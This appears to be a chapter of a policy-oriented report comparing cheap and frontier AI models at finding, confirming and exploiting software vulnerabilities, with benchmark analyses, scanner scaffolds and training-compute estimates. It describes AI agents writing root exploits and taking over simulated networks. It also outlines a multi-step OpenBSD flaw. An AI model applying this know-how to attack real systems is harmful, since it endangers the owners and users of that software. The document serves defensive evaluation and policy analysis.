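A detector can also score well without recognizing flaws. Suppose most of the vulnerable functions in a training set parse network messages, and most of the safe ones draw buttons. A model can learn to flag message parsers, and it will do well on any test with the same mix.

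Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, looked for this problem in five open-weight models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They took about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions from public records of real fixes and built two datasets. One pairs vulnerable functions with unrelated safe functions from the same fixes, and the other pairs them with their own patched versions, which may differ by a single line. A model that understands the flaw should do well on both.

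They fine-tuned the models on the unrelated pairs. On more pairs of the same kind, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions and 23% of the safe ones, a difference of about 62 points. On functions paired with their patched versions, it flagged 97% of the vulnerable code and 94% of the patched code, a difference of three points. The other four models also flagged patched code about as often as vulnerable code, at rates of about 94% or 95%.

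Part of this collapse may come from the test itself. Both datasets use the same vulnerable functions, yet Qwen3-8B recognized 84% of them in one test and 97% in the other, probably because the training data for the first dataset included some of the vulnerable functions in the second test. The model would then have already seen those functions labeled as vulnerable and would flag near-copies of them too. But this can't explain the whole collapse, because models that the team trained and tested on the patched pairs also did poorly. Without reasoning, they flagged vulnerable code only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than patched code.

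Huang and colleagues also trained the models to write out their reasoning before the verdict, using explanations from a stronger model that had been given the right answer. The false alarm rate on patched code fell to between 40% and 65%. But the models also flagged far fewer of the vulnerable functions, and the two rates still differed by only 3 to 6 points, so most of the improvement came from flagging less code overall. Reasoning did make the models steadier when the team renamed variables, added comments or inserted code that never runs. These changes lowered the F1 scores of the models without reasoning by about 4 to 7 points but hardly affected the models with reasoning.

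These results do not show that every fine-tuned model is poor at finding flaws. The labels in the three source datasets are only known to be more than 50% accurate, and some patched functions are still vulnerable, so no detector could get a perfect score. A single function also often lacks the information a reviewer would need. For example, a function that relies on another to check a message's length looks vulnerable whether or not the other function does so.

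VulnLLM-R's training addressed some of the same weaknesses. Nie and colleagues first used only patched functions as safe examples, but the model learned shortcuts, so they added ordinary functions. They also trained a version that gave its verdict without reasoning. This version beat the reasoning version on the full Python test, 0.797 to 0.723, but on types of flaw absent from the training data it scored 0.497 to the reasoning version's 0.719. The results for C show the same pattern, less strongly. A test made of familiar types would have favored the version that does worse on unfamiliar ones, which matters because attackers look for flaws that nobody has catalogued yet.

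A test score also depends on what the prompt gives the model. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), fine-tuning raised a seven-billion-parameter model's verdict accuracy from 4.8% to 96.6%. But every prompt already contained the correct verdict, along with evidence from a static analyzer or from the developers' repair. The test measured whether the model could put this information into a fixed format that a program can check, which is useful for explaining an analyzer's reports to developers. Akhond and colleagues state that it does not measure detection.

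### Searching a whole project

In real use, the model isn't told which function to examine, so Nie and colleagues placed VulnLLM-R in a scaffold that works through a project function by function. For each one, the scaffold picks three random paths by which the program could reach it from a harness and shows the model all the code on those paths. The model can then request other functions by name for a limited number of rounds. In the five challenge projects, this meant checking 8,826 functions for 25 flaws.

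The scaffold found more flaws than CodeQL, RepoAudit or the fuzzers, whether it ran VulnLLM-R, o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. VulnLLM-R needed less than an hour per project on one GPU. It found about as many flaws as the two commercial models, except in Nginx, where it sometimes missed connections between distant parts of the code. The team suspects the commercial models did better there because they had learned about Nginx, a widely used program, in pretraining.

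VulnLLM-R also raised the fewest false alarms of the three. In FreeRDP, which contained two of the 25 flaws, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. The team counted a flaw as found if the model flagged any function that the official patch changed, so a model that flags 55% of all functions at random has at least a 55% chance of finding each flaw. The commercial models' detection results therefore partly reflect how many functions they flagged, and the small model's similar result is more impressive than it looks because it raised fewer alarms.

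The team also ran the system on the latest versions of five popular projects and found 15 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. These results are the best evidence that a seven-billion-parameter model can do real security work when a scaffold supplies the right code. The test was small, though, with 25 flaws in five projects, more than half of them in Nginx, and the general models it included date from early 2025. The results support part of Fort's argument, that a model that is cheap to run can be used to read everything, but they cannot show how VulnLLM-R would compare with the frontier models of late 2026.

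Dahiya and colleagues tested a different kind of search, in which the tester has ordinary user accounts but cannot see the source code. They built five web applications, including a shop and a bank, with 118 flaws between them. They then ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four set-ups:

- With only the address and an instruction to look for flaws, it found 17.
- With a controllable browser and Burp Suite, a standard program for intercepting and replaying web traffic, it found 36.
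- With a separate agent and a written testing procedure for each type of flaw, it found 83.
- With the procedure fixed in code, and with ordinary code instead of the model deciding whether a flaw was real, it found 68.

The procedures describe how an experienced tester works. For example, to check whether one customer can read another's records, the agent logs in as both, requests the first customer's data from the second account and compares the replies. It reports a flaw only if the second account received data that belongs to the first. The fourth set-up found fewer flaws than the third, but it took about 15 minutes and cost $3 to $5 per application, and it relied less on the model's judgment. Relying on that judgment can produce many false reports. When the team ran the third set-up with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reported 48 real flaws and 45 false ones.

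The scaffold clearly mattered more than the extra tools. But SuperIntel wrote the applications and the procedures, and it used the same applications to generate training data for its own models. Those models' scores would therefore be weak evidence of how they perform on unfamiliar software. The counts above come from Claude Code, which runs on a frontier company's models. SuperIntel says its own models gave similar results in the fourth set-up, where the fixed code did most of the checking.

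Cisco's open-weight Antares models, which have between 350 million and 3 billion parameters, find the places in a codebase where a type of flaw described by the user occurs. This task falls between judging one function and searching with no guidance. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026) reported their release in July. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest would take up about 0.7 gigabytes, so a company could run it on an ordinary laptop without sending its code to anyone.

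Cisco claims that its Antares models beat Gemini and GPT-class systems while running faster and far more cheaply (Constantin, 2026, *Cisco's tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*). This is again a vendor's claim about its own product, and it concerns a task in which the user has already said what to look for. That suits a company that has just learned of a new type of flaw and wants to check its own code for it. It is less useful for finding a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

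### What specialized training adds to a large open model

Some vendors start from much larger models and do not always build for source code alone. In autumn 2026, the security company Cantina and Yeta Labs released apex-flash-1, which has about 321 billion parameters, with about 18 billion active at each step. According to Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), Cantina started from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and published the result under a license that lets anyone use and change it. Le Fil IA is a French news site where AI agents write and publish articles without prior human review, so Cantina's own documents would be a better source for the figures.

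Cantina's training set had only 150 tasks, three made from each of 50 real vulnerability cases. The model could read the source code in two of the three versions. Cantina used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Most of the changes went into a small set of added parameters, although Cantina also retrained some of the original ones. GRPO had made VulnLLM-R worse. The results may differ because Cantina's tasks have a solution to reach, so a model gains nothing by calling everything safe.

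About 72% of the cases involve permissions, identity or the boundaries between users, and another 18% involve accounting or numerical precision. Ordinary fuzzers would miss nearly all of these flaws. A specialized model adds a capability here that the older tools lack.

Cantina tested the model on 60 tasks made from 20 further cases that it had kept out of training. Each model had one attempt per task:

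| Model | Tasks solved (of 60) | Share solved | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (the base model) | 36 | 60.0% | $4.56 |
| apex-flash-1 | 40 | 66.7% | $2.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 High | 43 | 71.7% | $74.68 |

The cost difference is large enough to trust. Opus 5 cost roughly $1.24 per task, about 31 times as much as apex-flash-1 at 4 cents. Training also cut the base model's cost by about half. Since apex-flash-1 is the same size as its base model, it probably reached its answers in fewer steps.

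The differences in skill are much less certain. With 60 tasks, apex-flash-1's score of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 54% to 77%. The range is about 47% to 71% for the base model and 59% to 81% for Opus 5, so all three overlap. Because the models attempted the same tasks, a fairer comparison uses only the tasks where two models had different results. In the best case for Cantina, apex-flash-1 solved everything the base model solved and four more tasks. If the two models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and all four would favor apex-flash-1 one time in 16. If each model also solved some tasks that the other missed, the evidence is weaker. The same reasoning applies to Opus 5's three-task lead over apex-flash-1.

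Even this overstates what the test can show. The 60 tasks come from only 20 cases, and a model that understands a case will probably solve more than one version of it, so the sample is closer to 20 independent tasks than 60. A convincing test of a seven-point improvement would need several hundred separate cases. Cantina, which sells security services, chose the cases and ran the test, and its test cases may resemble its training cases more than other code would.

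A buyer could run apex-flash-1 about 30 times for the price of one run of Opus 5. But as in the earlier $1,000 example, the extra runs help only if the model fails on different tasks each time. The buyer also needs a way to pick out the successful attempt. Nie and colleagues asked VulnLLM-R about the same code up to 16 times and took the majority verdict, but the results hardly improved. A majority vote would have corrected many random mistakes, so the model was probably making the same ones each time. The result may be different for tasks like Cantina's, where one success is enough.

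Frontier companies also sell specialized versions of their cheaper models. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's version as a quick and efficient way for defenders to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. Here too, the developer starts from a capable general model and adds security training.

Cantina's test and the VulnLLM-R work both suggest that much of a specialized model's skill comes from the general model it starts from. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 36 of the 60 tasks before Cantina had trained it. When Nie and colleagues repeated the VulnLLM-R recipe on Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of almost the same size, the F1 score rose from 0.730 to 0.798 on Python and from 0.601 to 0.649 on C and C++, and fell slightly on Java. If so, a halt that spared small training runs would leave Cantina free to make its model cheaper and perhaps somewhat better, but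 much of the next version's skill would have to come from the general model underneath.

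## What frontier models still do better than cheap ones

VulnLLM-R and apex-flash-1 performed nearly as well as much more expensive models, but mostly on tasks that their makers had narrowed in advance. How much a frontier halt would set back defenders or attackers depends on the tasks that the strongest general models do much better than cheap ones. The public argument about which tasks those are began in April 2026, when Anthropic described what Claude Mythos Preview could do and Fort replied for AISLE within two days.

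### Anthropic's search and AISLE's reply

Anthropic had Mythos Preview search whole programs in its simple scaffold, starting with the files most likely to contain a flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on, so that the copies wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. One more copy read the finished reports and threw out the trivial ones. For almost every flaw, humans contributed only the opening prompt to the search.

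The oldest flaw the team found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, and an attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers network connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the team paid for a thousand runs because nobody could tell beforehand which one would succeed. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to combine three facts that each look harmless alone. OpenBSD checks one end of a range of numbers that another machine sends, but not the other. Its way of comparing such numbers gives wrong answers when they are extremely far apart. As a result, two conditions that should exclude each other can both be true, and the code that runs in that case crashes the system.

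Fort cut out the function that contained each flaw and asked eight cheap or open-weight models whether it had security problems, rather than repeating the search. For the FreeBSD flaw, he also told them that the function handled credentials from the network and that the sender set the length. Each model got one request and no tools.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw and rated it high or critical. Seven of them miscounted the space left in memory as 96 bytes instead of 88, but this didn't change their verdicts. The models differed sharply on the OpenBSD flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model that uses 5.1 billion of its parameters at each step, worked out the whole chain, and it suggested a fix close to the real one. Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Several others noticed that the program could crash but not how anyone could trigger the crash. Qwen3 32B, which had given the FreeBSD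 flaw a near-maximum severity score, called the OpenBSD code robust.

A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort retested six of the models, three times each, on both versions. The table shows the results for the repaired code next to his grades for the OpenBSD analysis.

| Model | Runs that correctly cleared the repaired FreeBSD code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
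|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| Gemma 4 31B | not tested | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

The six models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. At those rates, if half the functions were vulnerable and half repaired, only 60% of the models' reports would be correct, compared with 50% for a program that flagged every function. Huang and colleagues found that small fine-tuned models also report flaws in repaired code. Fort accepts the result and says the system around the model therefore has to catch these errors.

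Expensive models have odd failures too. Fort gave more than 25 models the Java exercise in which a list discards the user's input before it can reach the database. GPT-OSS-20b, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 traced the list correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every version of GPT-5.4 except Pro got it wrong. But GPT-OSS-120b, the best model in the table, also failed. The exercise is a single question from a public collection that large models have probably seen in training, so it is weak evidence of which models are better overall. It supports Fort's narrower point that a model's rank on one security task doesn't reliably predict its rank on the next.

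### Finding the flaw without being told where to look

One objection is that Fort had already done the hard part by giving the models the faulty function, which removed the scanning stage. Detection is also easier when the prompt mentions that the sender controls the length, because that hints at the missing check. Semgrep, which makes the analyzer of the same name, gave models less help, telling them only which files to examine, and they mostly failed.

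Fort, in *System Over Model*, answered with a scanner that reads everything. It is a single program of about 1,700 lines, and by default it uses GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. It works through a codebase one file at a time, in three stages:

1. The model writes a short briefing on the file, covering what the file does, where outside data enters and which areas of memory have a fixed size.
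2. A second request gives the model the file, the briefing and examples of common flaws, and asks it to find vulnerabilities.
3. The model reviews each finding over several rounds with instructions to be skeptical. It can run text searches across the rest of the codebase, and a last request makes the final decision.

The scanner never runs the code or chooses what to read next. It handles each file separately, so it can process a hundred at once.

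Fort first ran six models three times each in the scanner on the full file of 1,653 lines, and they found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired function every time when given one bare request. Inside the scanner it never did, although it now missed the real flaw in one of three runs. The model had received no further training, so the improvement came from the scaffold.

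The test is still easier than real use. Fort knew that this file contained a flaw of the kind his prompts describe. He also counted only reports of that flaw, so his results would omit any false alarms in the file. The scanner's published tests also leave out the OpenBSD flaw, on which the models had differed most.

Fort then spent ten hours scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of reports survived the automatic triage, many of them wrong. Fort's team sorted them by the scanner's confidence and closely examined the top 30 to 40, several of which were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing service confirmed a bug in it and prepared to commit the fix. Another report described a memory error about 26 years old in the networking code, which FreeBSD's security team began to investigate.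 Fort says that whether an attacker could use it appears to depend on how the machine is set up.

All of this, with a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and every test, cost less than $100 in model fees. The work is good evidence that a cheap model can find previously unreported bugs in heavily reviewed code without anyone pointing to them. It is weaker evidence that cheap models can do the whole job, because the team used AI coding assistants for the close examination, and these probably ran on stronger models. Fort also concedes that his scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE found with its full system. He tested it in detail on one of them, chosen because the scanner did best on it. GPT-5.4 found that flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4-nano found it in one.

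*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a middle course between one cheap request per file and Anthropic's free-roaming agents. Its workflow has a model test suspected flaws in stages, first in a single function, then in several parts of the program together, and finally in a complete virtual machine. The author first tried it on the OpenBSD flaw and reproduced the crash, with help from fuzzing and a good deal of manual steering. After he built the lessons into the prompts, the next investigations ran without steering. Reproducing a published flaw is much easier than discovering one, since someone has already shown that it exists, but his experience suggests that some of an expert's guidance can be built into the scaffold and reused.

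TechSpot (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, one of the larger open-weight models, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

### Turning flaws into working attacks

In Anthropic's own tests, the gap between models seems to widen as the task moves from finding flaws to exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues ran models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from 1 for a basic crash to 5 for full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many, but only Mythos Preview reached the highest level.

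OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel in November 2026 is the largest published example of the whole process. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of AI agents that finds flaws, checks them, writes exploits and drafts patches without human help. It looked for flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine take over as its administrator. An attacker needs some access to the machine before such a flaw is useful, but many break-ins pass through this step. A Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), gives the numbers at each stage:

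1. The agents picked out 5,034 sections of code that looked risky. These came to about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel.
2. They reported 2,308 suspected flaws in those sections.
3. They reproduced 1,724 of these in an isolated environment.
4. They wrote 1,169 working exploits that gave administrator rights, covering 948 different flaws.

OpenAI says the system also produced patches for all 948 flaws. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) compares this with prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for one such exploit at hacking contests. The difference is large, though the figures are not directly comparable because a prize has to cover a contestant's failures and leave a profit.

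The same article shows how much depends on the target. OpenAI tested the exploits on ordinary versions of Linux with their standard protections switched on, and on the hardened system from Google's kernelCTF contest, which exposes much less of the kernel to attack. Only 21 of the exploits for administrator rights worked on the hardened system, about 2% of the total. Still, that is close to the 26 that all the 2026 contestants together had demonstrated by early November.

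OpenAI spent about 43 cents for each line of code it examined closely, more than 30,000 times what Fort spent per line, mostly because the work was different. Fort's scan produced a short list of suspected flaws that people still had to check, while OpenAI's system confirmed flaws, exploited them and drafted repairs. A defender with $100 can get a list like Fort's, but nobody has yet shown that a cheap model can do what OpenAI's system did at any price.

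### How much of the gain comes from the model

OpenAI found in its Linux run that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays the main comparison, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 with the same scaffold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra with extra security training, the day after it published the Linux results. OpenNET attributes the run to two older models, but other reports describe an unreleased model, which fits GPT-6 Cyber. Fort's argument that the system matters more than the model cannot explain the difference in exploited flaws, because both models used the same scaffold.

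GPT-6 Cyber comes from a newer generation than GPT-5.6 Sol and has had security training that Sol had not, so either difference could contribute to the gap between them. Some of the gap may also come from fewer refusals. GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber make a cleaner comparison because both had security training. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%. Much of this improvement probably came from the stronger general model underneath.

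Scores from different announcements should not be compared. OpenAI earlier reported a score of 39.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber, higher than its successor's 32.1%. The successor is unlikely to be that much worse, so OpenAI probably changed the test conditions. For the same reason, the earlier comparison between GPT-5.5-Cyber and the general models that followed it is less reliable than it looks.

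OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a tool for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes within limits set by the researcher. Outside Linux, OpenAI says the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla's classification gives this figure some support from outside OpenAI. The Linux comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol rests on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI sells access to the model that did better.

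### Breaking into a whole network

Exploiting a single flaw is one step in an attack on a company. An attacker usually has to get in, look around, find passwords or further flaws, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network.

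In December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The builders had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and the models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. These are general models, so the result is strong evidence that general improvement carries over to hacking.

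The conditions favored the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A real company would be harder to attack without these advantages. They do not explain the difference between the models, unless the older one faced harder conditions.

A modest improvement at each step of a long task can take a model from almost never finishing to almost always finishing. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and any failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes about 3% of its attempts. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Real agents can often go back and try again, so the effect is weaker for them. The example still shows why a cheap model can look nearly as good as a frontier model when tested on one function,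 and hopeless when tested on a network.

### Whether models find the same flaws

A defender who has a frontier model would gain nothing from adding a cheap one if the cheap one found only flaws that the frontier model also finds. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test of this by the security company Echo. Echo ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects, with the same scaffold and the same checks. The models produced 446 reports. Echo then removed repeats, false positives and flaws that no attacker could reach, which left 121 different issues.

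Of the 121 confirmed issues, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. Mythos 5.1 found the most overall, GPT-5.6 Sol led on one of the projects, and GLM-5.3 found some that the other two missed. Echo concludes that asking which model is best is the wrong question.

Different blind spots are one explanation, but chance could produce the same counts. Suppose the projects contain N issues that these models are able to find, and each model finds a random share p of them, independently of the others. Then:

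- one model alone finds 3p(1 − p)²N issues,
- exactly two models find 3p²(1 − p)N issues,
- all three find p³N issues.

Dividing the second expression by the first gives p/(1 − p), which is 20/100 in Echo's counts, so p is one sixth. N is then about 288, and all three models should share about 1.3 issues, close to the one that Echo found. Echo's counts would therefore be likely even if the models did not differ in the issues they can detect and each found a random sixth of a large pool. Three runs of one model might then overlap as little as Echo's three models did.

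To tell the explanations apart, a tester would have to run each model several times and compare how much its results overlap from run to run with how much they overlap with other models' results. Some evidence points to lasting differences. When Nie and colleagues asked VulnLLM-R about the same code up to 16 times, it mostly repeated its mistakes. But that was a small model judging a function it had been shown. An agent exploring a project also chooses where to look, and chance plays a larger part in that choice.

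What a defender should buy depends on whether repeated runs of a model find new issues. Echo paid about $22 to run GLM-5.3, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 for Mythos 5.1, so thirteen runs of GLM-5.3 cost less than one of Mythos 5.1. If each run found a random sixth of the pool, thirteen runs would find about 91% of it. If GLM-5.3 kept finding the same issues, the extra runs would add little, and the defender would do better to pay for a second model. Either way, one run of the strongest model misses most of the pool, so a cheap model adds something even for a defender who can afford Mythos.

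### Where the gap is narrow and where it is wide

**Scanning.** The gap is narrow for flaws visible within one file, because a cheap model can read every file instead of having to pick the right ones. Reading everything helps less when a flaw depends on code in distant files, because the reviewer has to decide which pieces to read together. VulnLLM-R did worse than commercial models on such connections in Nginx. Fort's scanner can search the rest of the codebase for text, which covers some of these cases.

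**Detection.** Cheap models reliably detect a missing length check when given the right function, and detect it most of the time in a long file. They are unreliable on flaws like the one in OpenBSD, where several harmless-looking facts combine. Price is an imperfect guide, since GPT-OSS-120b detected that flaw at a tiny fraction of the cost of Mythos Preview. But a defender cannot tell in advance which cheap model will detect which flaw.

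**Triage.** The gap between frontier and cheap models depends on whether a program can confirm the report. For memory errors, a sanitizer does most of the confirming, so the model's judgment matters little. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 Firefox bugs they sent to Mozilla from Opus 4.6 were real, though that model is far weaker at exploits than Mythos Preview. Judging how serious a flaw is takes more skill. Human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. Echo's three models together rated 45% of their findings high or critical, and only 26% kept that rating after testing. Echo found GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could really exploit, so some of the flaws that TechSpot reported as critical may be less serious.

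Frontier models also make this kind of error. In one widely used package, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behavior. After testing, Echo rated it low.

There is less evidence about patching than about any other stage, because none of these tests compares how well cheap and frontier models write patches. Most models that understand a flaw should be able to write a one-line fix, such as adding the missing comparison in FreeBSD. OpenAI's system drafted 948 patches, but a draft is only useful once the maintainers have checked that it fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else.

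The gap between frontier and cheap models is widest in building exploits. Fort asked his cheap models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave sensible answers, but he didn't run any of their ideas. None of the models found the solution Mythos Preview had used, and he says this kind of inventive engineering sets models like Mythos Preview apart. He expects the gap to shrink if cheap models get tools and room to experiment. The closest thing to a test of that is OpenAI's Linux comparison, where the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same scaffold as the stronger one and exploited about a sixth as many flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of OpenAI's leading models earlier in 2026, so a much smaller model would probably have exploited even fewer.

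## How much computing it takes to train a specialized security model

Developers of specialized security models rarely say how much computing they used. Anyone who knows a model's size and roughly how much text it processed can still make an estimate. The usual formula is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens processed

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Some models use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups per token. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026), for example, describes a security model with 137 billion parameters, of which 5 billion are active. Putting 137 billion into the formula would overstate the computing needed to train it by a factor of about 27.

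### Where the factor of 6 comes from

In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts the next one. Each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass requires about 2 FLOP per active parameter.

In the backward pass, the training program works back from the error to calculate how to change the model. This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One determines how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. Together they take 4 FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to 6.

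Reinforcement learning takes more computing because the model first has to write the attempts it will learn from. Writing takes a forward pass, which adds about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and raises the total to about 8. The formula omits some smaller amounts of computing, including part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant in very long texts. It also omits computing done on ordinary processors. For example, depthfirst's *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning* describes thousands of isolated test environments running at once, and none of the computing inside them counts as training FLOP.

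### Three worked estimates

Fine-tuning a small model with 7 billion parameters, all active, on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A billion tokens seems a reasonable guess, based on the published details of VulnLLM-R, which is the same size. Nie and colleagues collected 12,967 training samples and dropped any whose code and analysis together exceeded 32,000 tokens, so one pass through the data is at most 415 million tokens. One pass on the full analyses and one on the shortened versions come to at most 830 million tokens, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The true figure would be lower if most samples were well under the limit and higher if the team made more passes. The final round of training, on records of o3 at work, used only 1,183 functions and probably added little.

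Cantina used reinforcement learning on 150 tasks to train apex-flash-1, which has 18 billion active parameters. If the model made 1,000 attempts at each task and each attempt ran to 100,000 tokens, the attempts would total 15 billion tokens. Training would then have taken about 8 × (18 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The number of attempts and their length are both guesses, but prices give a rough check on the length. In the test that Le Fil IA reported, apex-flash-1 cost about 4 cents per task. depthfirst lists gpt-oss-120b at 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. At those prices, 4 cents buys between 66,000 and 260,000 tokens. Cantina's model probably costs more per token, which would mean the attempts were shorter than this.

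Attempts can also be much shorter by design. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cisco trained its small models to locate flaws, limiting each attempt to 15 turns of searching and reading and 16,384 tokens in total. The training program also cut the result of each command to 2,000 characters. With attempts of that length, the estimate for Cantina would fall to about 4 × 10²⁰.

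Pretraining a model with 3 billion parameters from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than 4,000 times as much computing as in the fine-tuning example, because the model processes 10,000 times as much text, though it is less than half the size of VulnLLM-R. Cisco's largest Antares model also has 3 billion parameters, but Cisco avoided pretraining it by starting from one of IBM's Granite models. Security firms have little reason to pretrain a model while they can download a good one for free.

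### Chips, days and dollars

Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI training, can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% use is a reasonable assumption. Sixteen H100s, which fill two ordinary AI servers, would do 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day.

The table also shows the cost of renting the chips at $2 to $4 per hour each, the range Vijay and colleagues give for H100s.

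| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 40% use | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 7 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 hours | $60–$120 |
| Reinforcement learning, 18 billion active parameters | 2 × 10²¹ | 4 days | $3,000–$6,000 |
| Any run of this size | 10²² | 18 days | $14,000–$28,000 |
| Any run of this size | 10²³ | 6 months | $140,000–$280,000 |
| Pretraining 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²³ | 11 months | $250,000–$500,000 |
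| Any run of this size | 10²⁴ | 5 years | $1.4–$2.8 million |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and estimates that such a run would cost around a million dollars. That time assumes the chips work at full speed. At 40% use, the run would take five years.

A small firm could easily afford the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. The full cost would be higher than the table shows, because firms also pay for staff, test environments and failed runs.

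Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. At two bytes per parameter, the 321 billion parameters of apex-flash-1 take up about 642 gigabytes, although only 18 billion are active at a time. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes, so it could not quite store the model, even before making room for training. Sixteen chips could store it, but a developer might want more for the extra memory.

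Cisco trained its Antares models on a single server with eight H100s. At 40% utilization, that server would need about 36 days to reach 10²² FLOP. Cisco's runs therefore probably used less computing than that, unless they lasted more than a month.

### Counting the base model and the training data

The figures so far count only the security firm's own computing, but a regulator could also count the computing used to pretrain the general model the firm started from. That pretraining happens once, even if many firms build on the model, yet it makes up nearly all of the computing behind each firm's product.

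VulnLLM-R started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Assuming 10 trillion training tokens, pretraining that base model took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, some 12,000 times as much as fine-tuning VulnLLM-R. On the same assumption, the base model of Cantina's apex-flash-1 took about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 500 times the estimate for Cantina's own training. depthfirst trained dfs-mini1 by reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Because gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, depthfirst's own training took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it used as many tokens as in the Cantina example.

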